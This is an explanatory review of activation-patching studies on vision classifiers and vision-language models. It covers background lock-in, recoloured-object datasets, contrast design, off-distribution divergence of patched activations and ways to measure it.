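For each remaining pair, Wang and Lu ran the classifier on the original image and replaced the states at the cue's location with those from the altered image. If the logit for "waterbird" is 6 with a lake, 4 with a forest and 4.4 after the patch, the patch reproduces (6 − 4.4) / (6 − 4) = 0.8 of the effect of removing the lake. They call the cue "locked in" once this fraction stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row.

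They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Lock-in occurred in 86 to 93 percent of pairs, typically 57 to 66 percent of the way through the network. Huang and Chang found something similar on a smaller scale. Copying empty patches over the rectangle removed it from the count only in early layers, because by the later layers the information has reached other tokens.

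In ViT-B/16, the last layer's image tokens can't affect the prediction if the classifier uses only the CLS token, so some loss of control is inevitable and the finding is the depth at which it happens. ResNet-50 instead averages all the locations in its final layer before classifying. The background usually covers most of a Waterbirds image, and a location counts as background if at least a quarter of its area is background. Patching the background therefore replaces most of what enters the average, and should reproduce most of the cue's effect. This makes the reported lock-in rate of 90.8 percent for ResNet-50 on this dataset hard to explain. The scores for its last few layers would help check it.

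Wang and Lu also ran a control that replaced a background with another of the same type, such as one lake with another. This control didn't reproduce the pattern of early control followed by lock-in, which suggests that the type of background matters and not just the act of replacing it. They show example curves for this result but don't give a rate for the whole dataset.

They tested the choice of altered image more thoroughly on 2,312 pairs, comparing a background of the opposite type with one drawn at random from all backgrounds. Images that locked in late with one kind tended to do so with the other (rank correlation 0.79), but the median difference in lock-in depth was 0.11 of the network, or between one and two of the layers they tested. That is a large shift for a single image, since the middle half of the images in each main dataset spanned only 0.15 to 0.18 of the network. The average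 depth is therefore more trustworthy than the depth for any one image.

The classifiers had the same advantage and limitation as the counting model, because Wang and Lu fine-tuned them on these composites. A pasted bird may have an unnatural outline, but the outline is present in both images and largely cancels out. In Spawrious, another dataset they tested, the original images had no separate layers, so they used an inpainting model to make new backgrounds. As a result, only the altered image contains signs of editing. Lock-in still occurred in 86 to 89 percent of those pairs, so it doesn't seem to depend on perfectly matched composites.

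## Recoloured and resized objects: Visual CounterFact

A program can also alter a photograph without generating new content, by shifting one object's hue or changing its size. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), some of whom had earlier developed NOTICE, used both edits in *Pixels Versus Priors* to build Visual CounterFact, a dataset of pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue strawberry or a fly bigger than a strawberry. They wanted to know whether a VLM answers from the picture or from what it learned in training when the two disagree.

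### Four steps from object to edited picture

1. They chose objects with a well-known colour. One source was a psychology dataset in which people list the features of everyday things. An object qualified if at least 30 percent of the participants named the same colour, which gave 190 objects. GPT-4o suggested typical colours for the categories of two image collections, and the team dropped categories without one, such as clothing. This left 622 objects.
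2. They searched Google Images for each object on a white background. GPT-4o scored three candidates for the right object, the right colour, the background and realism, and the best one went into the dataset. After this step, 575 objects remained.
3. They chose a false property. For colour, they asked LLaVA-Next what colour the object is and drew at random from the five common colours with the lowest probability, avoiding similar pairs such as red and orange. For size, GPT-4o estimated each object's height and width, and they paired objects whose areas differed by at least a factor of ten.
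4. They outlined each object with the segmentation model SAM2 and edited it. For colour, they changed only the hue. For size, they scaled one object to 250 by 250 pixels and the other to 80 by 80, and stood both on the same dashed line so that the small one wouldn't look far away.

The result is 575 pairs of pictures for colour and 877 for size.

A hue shift keeps the strawberry's texture and shading, which an inpainting model might repaint. It has no effect on gray objects because they have no hue, so the team wrote separate rules for gray and black objects. It can also change how light an object is. The edit preserves brightness, defined as the largest of a pixel's three colour values. Pure yellow (255, 255, 0) and pure blue (0, 0, 255) are equally bright by this definition, but their three values average 170 and 85 respectively. A component that responds to overall lightness would therefore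 behave differently for a yellow banana and its blue copy.

In the size pairs, both pictures are composites, so neither has more signs of editing than the other. However, an object 250 pixels wide covers about 319 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, while one 80 pixels wide covers about 33. A researcher would therefore have to patch all the visual tokens together, as with mirrored photographs.

### Two questions about one picture

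Golovanevsky and colleagues compared how three VLMs (LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro) answered questions about the original and edited pictures, but did not patch activations between the pictures. They asked the models "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" With the edited pictures, the models answered 82 to 84 percent of the "this" questions correctly, but only 38 to 47 percent of the "most" questions. With the original pictures, they answered 84 to 87 percent of the "most" questions correctly, so the edits often changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

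The team then converted the last token's state at each layer into word probabilities. When LLaVA-Next received an image of a blue strawberry and a "most" question, the probability of "red" tended to rise in the middle and late layers before "blue" overtook it near the final layer.

To test causality, the researchers ran each model on the same edited picture with both questions, subtracted the last-token states for one question from those for the other, and averaged the difference over the dataset. Adding this average during new runs, in a window of four layers between layers 16 and 21, changed the answer from the usual colour to the pictured one in 90 to 94 percent of cases. The opposite change worked in 46 to 57 percent. For size, the change to the pictured size worked in 67 to 86 percent of cases, and the change to the usual size in 28 to 52 percent. The averages came from the dataset's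 own pictures, so the test items may have contributed to them.

The size results need more caution. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* reports that replacing "Which is bigger?" with "Which is smaller?" reduced agreement to 48 to 54 percent, close to chance, so the models may have been reacting partly to a keyword in the question.

### An unusual picture adds a second difference

Suppose a researcher uses the red strawberry for the clean run and the blue one for the corrupted run. The two runs then differ in colour, but also in whether the picture agrees with the model's knowledge (clean run) or conflicts with it (corrupted run).

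A component might add 1 to the logit of an object's usual colour whenever the picture contradicts it. It would add nothing for the red strawberry and raise "red" by 1 for the blue one. Copying its state from the red run into the blue run would then lower the logit difference between "red" and "blue" by 1. Patching would mark the component as relevant to colour, although its function is to respond to a conflict between the picture and the object's usual colour.

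The control is an edit between two equally ordinary colours. A car can be red or green without contradicting anything, so a component that handles conflicts should behave the same way in both runs. Step 1 of the pipeline removed the kind of object this control needs, such as clothing. Step 3 measures how probable each colour is for an object, which could be used to select objects with two about equally likely colours. Starting from a yellow car and shifting it to red and to green would be best, because both pictures would then be edited.

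Components that matter for both the cars and the strawberries probably process colour. Those that matter only for the strawberries may process the conflict, although strawberries and cars also differ in other ways. A second control keeps the object the same by pairing a blue strawberry with a purple one. Both colours contradict the model's knowledge, so the conflict is present in both runs and only the colour changes.

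### The same picture with a different question

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (June 2026) takes the opposite approach, using 467 of the recoloured pictures. In both runs the model receives the blue strawberry. One prompt asks "What color is this strawberry here?" and the other "What color is a strawberry usually?" The two contrasts create different differences between the runs, so they can find different components:

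| Component | Red and blue strawberry, same question | Red and green car, same question | Blue strawberry, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the colour from the picture | Differs | Differs | Same |
| Detects that the picture is unusual | Differs | Same | Same |
| Responds to what the question asks for | Same | Same | Differs |

The table describes components that do only one of these things. A late component that combines the question with the picture would differ in the first and last columns.

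The team copied states at the last token between the two runs in five models. They kept only pictures for which the model answered "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second. This left between 73 and 212 of the 467 pictures, so the results apply only to pictures that the model could disregard when asked to. The table gives the first layer at which a patch changed the answer in half of the examples.

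| Model | Layers | Pictures kept | State from "this here" into "usually" | State from "usually" into "this here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 36 | 73 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28 | 212 | 18 | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 32 | 80 | 12 | 31 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 26 | 121 | 13 | 25 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 42 | 177 | 31 | 40 |

In every model, it takes fewer layers to turn "red" into "blue" than "blue" into "red". The layer numbering appears to start at zero, so the last layer would be 31 in LLaVA-NeXT and 25 in PaliGemma 3B. Patching the last token in the final layer necessarily changes the answer. In these two models, every earlier patch from the "usually" run changed fewer than half of the answers.

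The team concludes that visual information is in place earlier than prior knowledge. But the picture is the same in both runs, so the copied state could contain only the instruction to answer from the picture, and later layers could then read "blue" from the visual tokens. Taking the state from a run on a purple strawberry would show whether it carries the colour or the instruction. The patched model would answer "purple" in the first case and "blue" in the second.

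### Heads found by each contrast

The team also patched single attention heads and selected the 2.5 to 4.8 percent with unusually large effects. They then switched off all the selected heads that promote the copied run's answer. As a check, they repeated the procedure with the more familiar contrast, which keeps the question the same and changes the picture from the original to the recoloured version. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed after they switched off the heads.

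| Model | Heads from two questions: "usually" answers | "this here" answers | Heads from two pictures: "usually" answers | "this here" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

In the check, no set of heads disturbed the answers about the picture as much as the first set disturbed the answers from memory, and the team treats this as confirmation. But the check also shows how much the choice of contrast matters. In the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads found by contrasting two questions support answers from memory, while those found by contrasting two pictures mainly support answers about the picture. The team reports that 61 percent of the heads from the picture contrast also appeared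 in the question contrast. This count seems to include heads that work against the copied run's answer, so a head could be in both lists with opposite roles.

The heads found from two questions do not seem to be specific to colour. The team repeated the search on a small set of other strange pictures, such as a snowplow clearing sand, and again found 66 of the original 74 promoting heads across the five models.

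As a next step, they propose testing each question with each picture, to find heads whose effect in the conflict is larger than the effects of the question and the picture added together. In one of the four cells, the red strawberry with "usually", the right answer is the same as with "this here", so the change in logit difference would be a better measure there than the recovery score.

### A sentence in place of the picture

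*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a construction that neither contrast has. Its benchmark, WhatIfVis, reuses pictures from Visual CounterFact and other collections and pairs each one with a sentence that makes the same false claim. The model receives either the picture or the sentence, along with an instruction to consider only that evidence or to ignore it.

The sentence version keeps the conflict with stored knowledge but removes the image. A component that matters for both versions is likely to resolve conflicts in general, and one that matters only for the picture is likely to depend on vision. Before any training on the task, six models followed the sentence in 73.9 percent of cases and the picture in 45.7 percent. When told to ignore the sentence or the picture, they did so about equally often, at 69.5 and 68.9 percent, so the extra difficulty with pictures is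 in using them.

The original models followed both instructions on the same example too rarely for patching, so the team fine-tuned them first. Patching attention outputs at the last token then pointed to a band of at most 12 layers in the middle to upper part of each network. Fine-tuning may have created part of this pattern, but a single direction learned at those layers also worked in the original models. It raised the share of examples with both answers right from 14.7 to 37.7 percent, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9 percent.

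### Which tokens hold the colour

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (April 2026) patched between the original and recoloured pictures in nine VLMs, with 100 pictures each. For a banana recoloured blue, the team copied states from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run, at a layer close to where "blue" overtakes "yellow" in the decoded predictions. Copying every position at once necessarily reproduces the yellow run's output, so it is only a ceiling for copying the image positions or the text positions alone. The table gives the number of answers, out of 100, that changed from the pictured colour to the usual one.

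| Model | Depth of the crossover | All positions | Image only | Text only | Image only, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 82 | 83 | 0 | 101% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 72 | 72 | 2 | 100% |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 60 | 58 | 0 | 97% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 42% | 78 | 77 | 1 | 99% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 52% | 73 | 73 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 84 | 84 | 0 | 100% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68 | 67 | 0 | 99% |
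| InternVL2 | 66% | 63 | 51 | 1 | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL | 71% | 82 | 57 | 0 | 70% |

Restoring only the image positions produces nearly the whole effect in the LLaVA models but only 70 percent of it in Qwen2-VL, where restoring only the text positions still changes nothing. These two results could both occur if the question's tokens already contain information about "blue" from the picture, because restoring either set of positions alone would then leave "blue" in the other.

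The team attributes the lower shares to architecture and notes that they disappear in larger models. Patching depth may be a simpler explanation, because the team patched the two models with low shares later in the network than the others, when more information could already have moved. Patching every model at several depths would distinguish between the two explanations.

Copying only the last token's state changed 0 to 1 percent of the answers, and the team concludes that this standard method fails for VLMs. The choice of layer probably explains the low rate. In LLaVA-NeXT, the crossover comes at about layer 13, but *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found that a last-token patch towards the usual colour changed half of the answers only at layer 31.

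### When the edit covers a single object

All of these image patches replaced every visual token, although the edit changed only the banana. Restoring only the banana's tokens can at best match the image-only result, so it is unlikely to recover more than about 70 percent of the full effect at the tested layer in Qwen2-VL. It could recover less, because the vision encoder spreads information to other tokens. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that, for their edited pictures, patching the critical word of the prompt had little effect compared with patching the edited region in early layers.

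*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* tested the narrower swap by recolouring two objects in each of 64 photographs, one at a time, from red to blue, and replacing only the visual tokens that overlap the recoloured object. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, replacing these tokens at the language model's input changed 65 to 74 percent of the answers to blue. In the original DeepStack model, the same replacement changed only 5 percent, but replacing the object's features that enter at later layers changed 63 percent. A researcher who patched only the input of that model would wrongly conclude that the object's tokens hardly matter.

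The team also asked about the object they had not edited, and at most 4 of these 128 control answers changed in any condition. This is a useful check that the swap doesn't push every answer towards "blue", but 74 of the control objects were already blue, so their answers could not show this effect.

With Visual CounterFact, a researcher can measure how far colour information has spread across tokens by running three separate patches at the same layer, on the strawberry's tokens, on all the visual tokens, and on all positions. The white background is the same in both pictures, so any gain from the second patch over the first comes from information that the model has moved into background tokens. Any further gain from the third comes from information that has reached the text tokens.

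## How far patching pushes activations off the training distribution

Even when the red and blue pictures are both clean edits, patching between them can create a combination of activations that no photograph would produce. Copying the strawberry's token activations from the red picture's run into the blue picture's run puts "red" vectors next to background tokens that may already carry some information about "blue".

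Patching can push activations off the training distribution in two ways. The corrupted image may be unlike the model's training data, for example when a researcher adds strong noise to the visual tokens. The patched run may also combine internal states that never occur together, even if both images are ordinary photographs.

The first risk arises before any patching. Noise with three times the usual standard deviation gives the language model much larger vectors than it normally receives, and Zhang and Nanda found that noise disrupted attention heads in GPT-2. A photograph of a goat largely avoids this risk because the model has processed many similar pictures, but it doesn't remove the second risk.

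### Why natural pictures still produce unnatural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain the second risk geometrically in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer represents each puppy photograph by two numbers, and the points for all such photographs fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. One photograph has the state (0.9, 0) and another has (0, 0.9). Patching the second photograph's second number into the first photograph's state gives (0.9, 0.9). Its distance from zero is √(0.81 + 0.81), or about 1.27, so it lies outside the circle even though both photographs are ordinary.

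Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoids this problem for every possible patch. The problem is less likely when the two pictures are more similar. For example, combining (0.9, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.4) in the same way gives (0.9, 0.4), which has a length of 0.98 and stays inside. An edited photograph may cause less mixing than a separate photograph of a goat, because most of its tokens start out almost the same as the original's.

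Patching a single attention head is much like the circle example, because the model adds the head's output from the puppy run to a vector built from the goat run. Patching a complete visual token copies a vector that the model actually produced, but the neighbouring tokens come from another picture.

Replacing every position in a layer avoids mixing clean and corrupted activations, but it always restores the clean answer and so can't locate anything. Localization therefore requires some mixing.

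### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues use "divergence" for any departure from the model's natural states and argue that it is often harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers in a state, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second does not affect that layer. Similarly, if only a number's sign matters, replacing 3 with 0.2 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

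Harmful divergence activates what they call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a layer's state consists of four numbers. One unit in the next layer adds the first two, subtracts the last two, and outputs 0 unless the result is positive.

| State | Numbers | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
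| Natural, class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Class B, changed to A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

To make the last state, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class-B state. The model now answers "A", but only because of a unit that is inactive for every natural state, so the result shows nothing about how the model normally recognizes class A.

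A patch can also cause problems that the original test doesn't reveal. In an extension of the example, the same patched state produces "A" in some contexts and a third answer, "C", in contexts where no natural state would produce "C". Similarly, an image patch might work for "Is this a puppy or a goat?" but disrupt the answer to "What color is the animal?" Grant and colleagues recommend testing patches in several contexts, although no one can test them all.

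Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the model normally uses a state to produce the answer, but it doesn't refute the claim that the state can control the answer.

### Three ways to measure the distance

Each measure needs a reference set, which the researcher builds by running the model on several thousand ordinary images with ordinary questions and saving the states at the layer of interest.

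The researcher measures the distance from the patched state to the nearest state in a reference set of natural states. This assumes nothing about how natural states are distributed. However, a few dimensions with large values can dominate the distance, and a small reference set makes ordinary states look unusual.

**Mahalanobis distance.** This measure takes into account how much each dimension normally varies and which dimensions vary together:

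D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here, h is the patched state, μ is the average of the reference states, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose two dimensions each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.0 and 4.5. Each value in (1, −1) is typical on its own, but the combination is rare. A patch that takes the first value from (1, 1) and the second from (−1, −1) would produce (1, −1).

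The formula treats the natural states as a single cloud around their average. If they form two separate clusters, a point midway between them can score 0 even though no natural state lies there. A fixed threshold is also a poor choice because typical distances grow with the layer's dimension, and are about √1024, or 32, in a 1,024-dimensional layer. Researchers can set a better threshold using natural states held out of the reference set.

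*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds this check into a software library for models that score text. The library labels a patch with a large distance as harmless if it has a small effect on the output and as pernicious if it has a large one. This rule is too simple, because researchers also expect a large effect from patching an important component, and a small effect in one context doesn't rule out a large one elsewhere.

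**Earth mover's distance** measures how far one set of states must move to become another. For two sets of N states, it is the smallest average distance between paired states over all one-to-one pairings of the sets. If the natural states are 0 and 2 and the patched states are 1 and 3, the best pairing matches 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, so the distance is 1.

This distance is an average, so it can hide rare problems. If one patched state in 100 moves by 20 and the others don't move, the distance is only 0.2. Two samples of natural states also differ slightly, so the researcher has to report the distance between them as a baseline.

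Grant and colleagues did this for three methods on language models: adding an average difference, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks states into simpler features), and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions in a state to swap. All three produced states farther from the natural set than the baseline. Most image studies instead copy the activations of a head or token directly.

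When a researcher copies a complete token vector unchanged from the puppy run, the distance at the patched token is close to zero because the vector is a natural state. The unnatural combination appears only when later layers process the copied vector together with the rest of the goat run, so the researcher should measure the states in those layers.

### A remedy that needs training

To reduce divergence in DAS, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to its training:

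penalty = ½ ‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

Here, ĥ is the patched state and c is the average of natural states with the properties the patched state should have. If the patch should produce a red car on a wet road, c would be the average state for real pictures of red cars on wet roads. With a small weight on the penalty, the earth mover's distance fell and DAS stayed as accurate.

Training on a version of the penalty alone, using artificial data, reduced the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent. Smaller distances also went with better accuracy when the learned directions were applied to a different set of classes.

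The remedy has two limits for image patching. The penalty cannot be applied when copying a head's output, because copying involves no training. The target is also an average, which need not be a natural state. In the four-number example, the average of the two class-A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the model does not classify as A. The blended inputs that Nikankin and colleagues used to calculate gradients raise the same concern. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

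### Looking for the wrong mechanism directly

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify harmful patches. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, because in an ordinary model no one knows which patches succeed through such a pathway. The planted units stayed inactive on every prompt in the benchmark. Liu and Chen switched these units off after a patch to see whether its success had depended on them.

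They also proposed a test that doesn't require knowing where the pathway is, called hidden-pathway contribution:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the normal range of each MLP neuron in the layers after the patch, separately for each answer.
2. Apply the patch and record the answer and the logit difference.
3. Repeat the patched run, but force each of those neurons to stay within its normal range for that answer.
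4. Divide the loss in logit difference by the typical logit difference in natural runs.

If the logit difference is 3.5 after the patch and 0.5 with the neurons restricted, and a typical difference is 3, the score is (3.5 − 0.5) / 3 = 1, which means the answer depends heavily on unusual activity.

The table compares this test with distances at the patched state, using only patches that produced the intended answer. Each number is the chance that a success through a planted pathway scores higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover four models and two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" and choosing "he" or "she".

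| Test | Some neurons leave their normal range | All neurons stay in their normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Restricting neurons to their range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving activity towards natural states, then restricting it | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance to the nearest natural state often did worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine change often has to be larger.

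The high scores in the first column are partly a result of the test's design, because restricting neurons to their normal range is close to switching off a planted unit that is normally inactive. The second column is the harder test, in which only the combination of neuron values is unusual, as in the state (1, −1). No method worked reliably on it.

In the unmodified models, no successful copy of a complete state scored above 1. This is reassuring for plain patching, but the score missed nearly all of the planted pathways that kept neurons in their normal range. The copied states also came from natural prompts that differed in one variable, so the result doesn't cover noise.

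Methods that search for a patch are more vulnerable. When a model contained planted pathways whose neurons left their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share to under 5 percent.

The test should also work for a question like "Is this a puppy or a goat?", since a researcher can record normal ranges from real photographs of each animal. However, Liu and Chen restricted neurons only at the last token. A patch on visual tokens can act through many other positions, so the test would have to include those positions too.

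### Larger changes and larger interactions

Liu and Chen also cite a finding that doesn't depend on hidden pathways. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that a component's measured effect can depend on the state of the rest of the model, and that this interaction tends to grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. They calculate it from four runs:

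interaction = clean − restored − damaged + corrupted

Each term is an output score, such as the logit difference. "Restored" is the corrupted run with the component's clean state patched in, and "damaged" is the clean run with its corrupted state patched in. The earlier model needs both floppy ears and a short muzzle to answer "puppy". If its score is 1 for "puppy" and 0 otherwise, the interaction for the ear component is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Component B in the toy model only adds to the scores, so its interaction is 4 − 4 − (−4) + (−4) = 0.

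The interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how much the component changes, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how strongly the later computation curves. If that computation is linear, the interaction is zero at any distance. For six attention heads in GPT-2 small, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

This affects which heads look important. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, restoring and damaging heads gave almost the same ranking (correlation 0.996). On the sentences about John and Mary, the correlation was 0.919 when the researchers swapped the names, 0.509 with a less similar altered sentence, and 0.15 with that same sentence in the larger GPT-2 medium.

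The same probably applies to images, so the rankings should agree more for a recoloured strawberry than for two unrelated photographs or strong noise. This problem is separate from being off-distribution, because two natural photographs can also be far apart. Researchers can measure it by patching in both directions with the same image pairs.

### What image studies have measured

Several studies have measured how corruption changes the internal states of vision models, but none uses one of the distances above to compare noise, blur, edits and paired photographs on the same items.

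*HOLE* (2025) grouped the activations in layer 11 of a vision transformer into clusters. Clean images from ten classes formed 33 clusters. Mild motion blur gave 34, mild Gaussian noise gave 58, and the strongest noise gave 128. Of the four corruptions, noise was the most disruptive and fog the least. Noise also reduced accuracy the most and fog the least, so noise may simply have been the stronger corruption. The result doesn't show which corruption would push activations further off-distribution if all four reduced accuracy equally.

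Hegde and colleagues adjusted the noise strength for each VLM until the clean and noisy image vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. This was sensible because the typical size of these vectors varied more than tenfold between models. But equal similarity at the input didn't produce equal changes inside the models. They measured these changes by dividing the distance between the clean and corrupted states by the length of the clean state. In the first eight layers, this ratio peaked at 0.93 in VILA-U and 2.0 in Anole. In the later layers, it peaked at 0.72 in VILA-U and 34 in Anole.

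A large ratio doesn't prove that a state is off-distribution, because the states for images of a puppy and a goat can also be far apart. A ratio of 34 is stronger evidence, since it means the corrupted state is at least 33 times as long as the clean one. Comparing its length with those of states from other ordinary images would show whether it is off-distribution.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a change. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) measures the distance between the average embedding of clean medical images and that of corrupted ones. If corruption moves one state by (1, 0) and another by (−1, 0), the changes cancel and this distance is 0.

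Piórczyński and colleagues found that most of the change in visual tokens differs from token to token within an image, and that this part was the largest at every layer they examined. Matching the mean and variance of each dimension to clean values repaired most of the damage for a simple classifier that used pooled states. The same kind of correction did little for the VLMs themselves, so matching these statistics doesn't guarantee normal behaviour.

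One of their experiments is more encouraging about mixed states. When they moved every token part of the way from its corrupted state to its clean state, accuracy improved in proportion to how far the tokens moved. Blending states from two versions of the same photograph therefore doesn't seem to cause sudden failure, but blending states from photographs of a tree and a book could.

Batra and colleagues compared replacing an image with another from the same dataset, with a gray image and with random pixels. The image from the same dataset lowered the average response of their spatial, safety and text-reading features by 7.2, 4.2 and 16.6 percent, less than the gray image or random pixels did in every case. But the replacement image may contain some of the same content, as Batra and colleagues point out, so a smaller drop doesn't show that the activations it produces are more natural.

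The ranking of image corruptions by off-distribution risk is based mostly on argument. Noise on the visual tokens is probably the riskiest, because it bypasses the encoder. Pixel noise, blur and blank pictures pass through the encoder but can be rare in training. Edited photographs are closer to ordinary ones, apart from traces of editing, and unedited photographs are the safest. This order applies only to the corrupted image. For the mixed states that patching creates, a careful edit is probably safer than an unrelated photograph.

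### A test that compares corruptions

A researcher could replace much of this argument with measurements. For the question "Is this a puppy or a goat?", the experiment would have five steps:

1. Select several hundred puppy photographs that the model identifies correctly. For each one, prepare a goat photograph, an edit that turns the puppy into a goat, a blurred copy, a copy with pixel noise, a run with noise on the visual tokens, and a photograph of an empty lawn.
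2. Adjust the blur and both kinds of noise until accuracy falls to about 50 percent, so that they do similar damage.
3. Save the states for several thousand other photographs with the same question. Use half to calculate μ and Σ for each layer and type of token, and the other half to find the normal range of Mahalanobis distances.
4. Measure the distance at every layer in the clean, corrupted and patched runs.
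5. Patch the same attention heads with each corruption, rank them by their effect on the logit difference, and compare the rankings.

The distances in step 4 show whether the corrupted image or the patch is pushing activations off the training distribution. If a late layer has a distance of 31 in the clean run, 33 with the goat photograph and 40 after a patch, the patch has created an unusual mixture of clean and corrupted activations. If the distance is 90 with noise and 85 after a patch, most of the problem comes from the corrupted image.

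For step 5, suppose the researcher ranks LLaVA's 1,024 heads once using noise and once using goat photographs, and the two top-20 lists share 12 heads. Two random lists of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average, so 12 is a large overlap. To judge whether the eight mismatches matter, the researcher can split the photographs into two halves and repeat the goat experiment on each. If the top-20 lists from the two halves share only 13 heads, the difference between noise and goats is hardly larger than ordinary sampling variation.

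A low overlap wouldn't prove that noise gives misleading results, because noise should also reveal components like A in the toy model. The empty lawn helps because, like noise, it removes the animal, but it is an ordinary photograph. Heads that appear with both noise and the lawn probably help to recognize animals. Heads that appear only with noise are worth checking for hidden pathways by restricting later neurons to their normal ranges.

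The full experiment, with six corruptions, would take more than three weeks at the speed Golovanevsky and colleagues reported for LLaVA. Attribution patching could narrow the list of heads first, as long as the researcher confirms the final candidates with activation patching.
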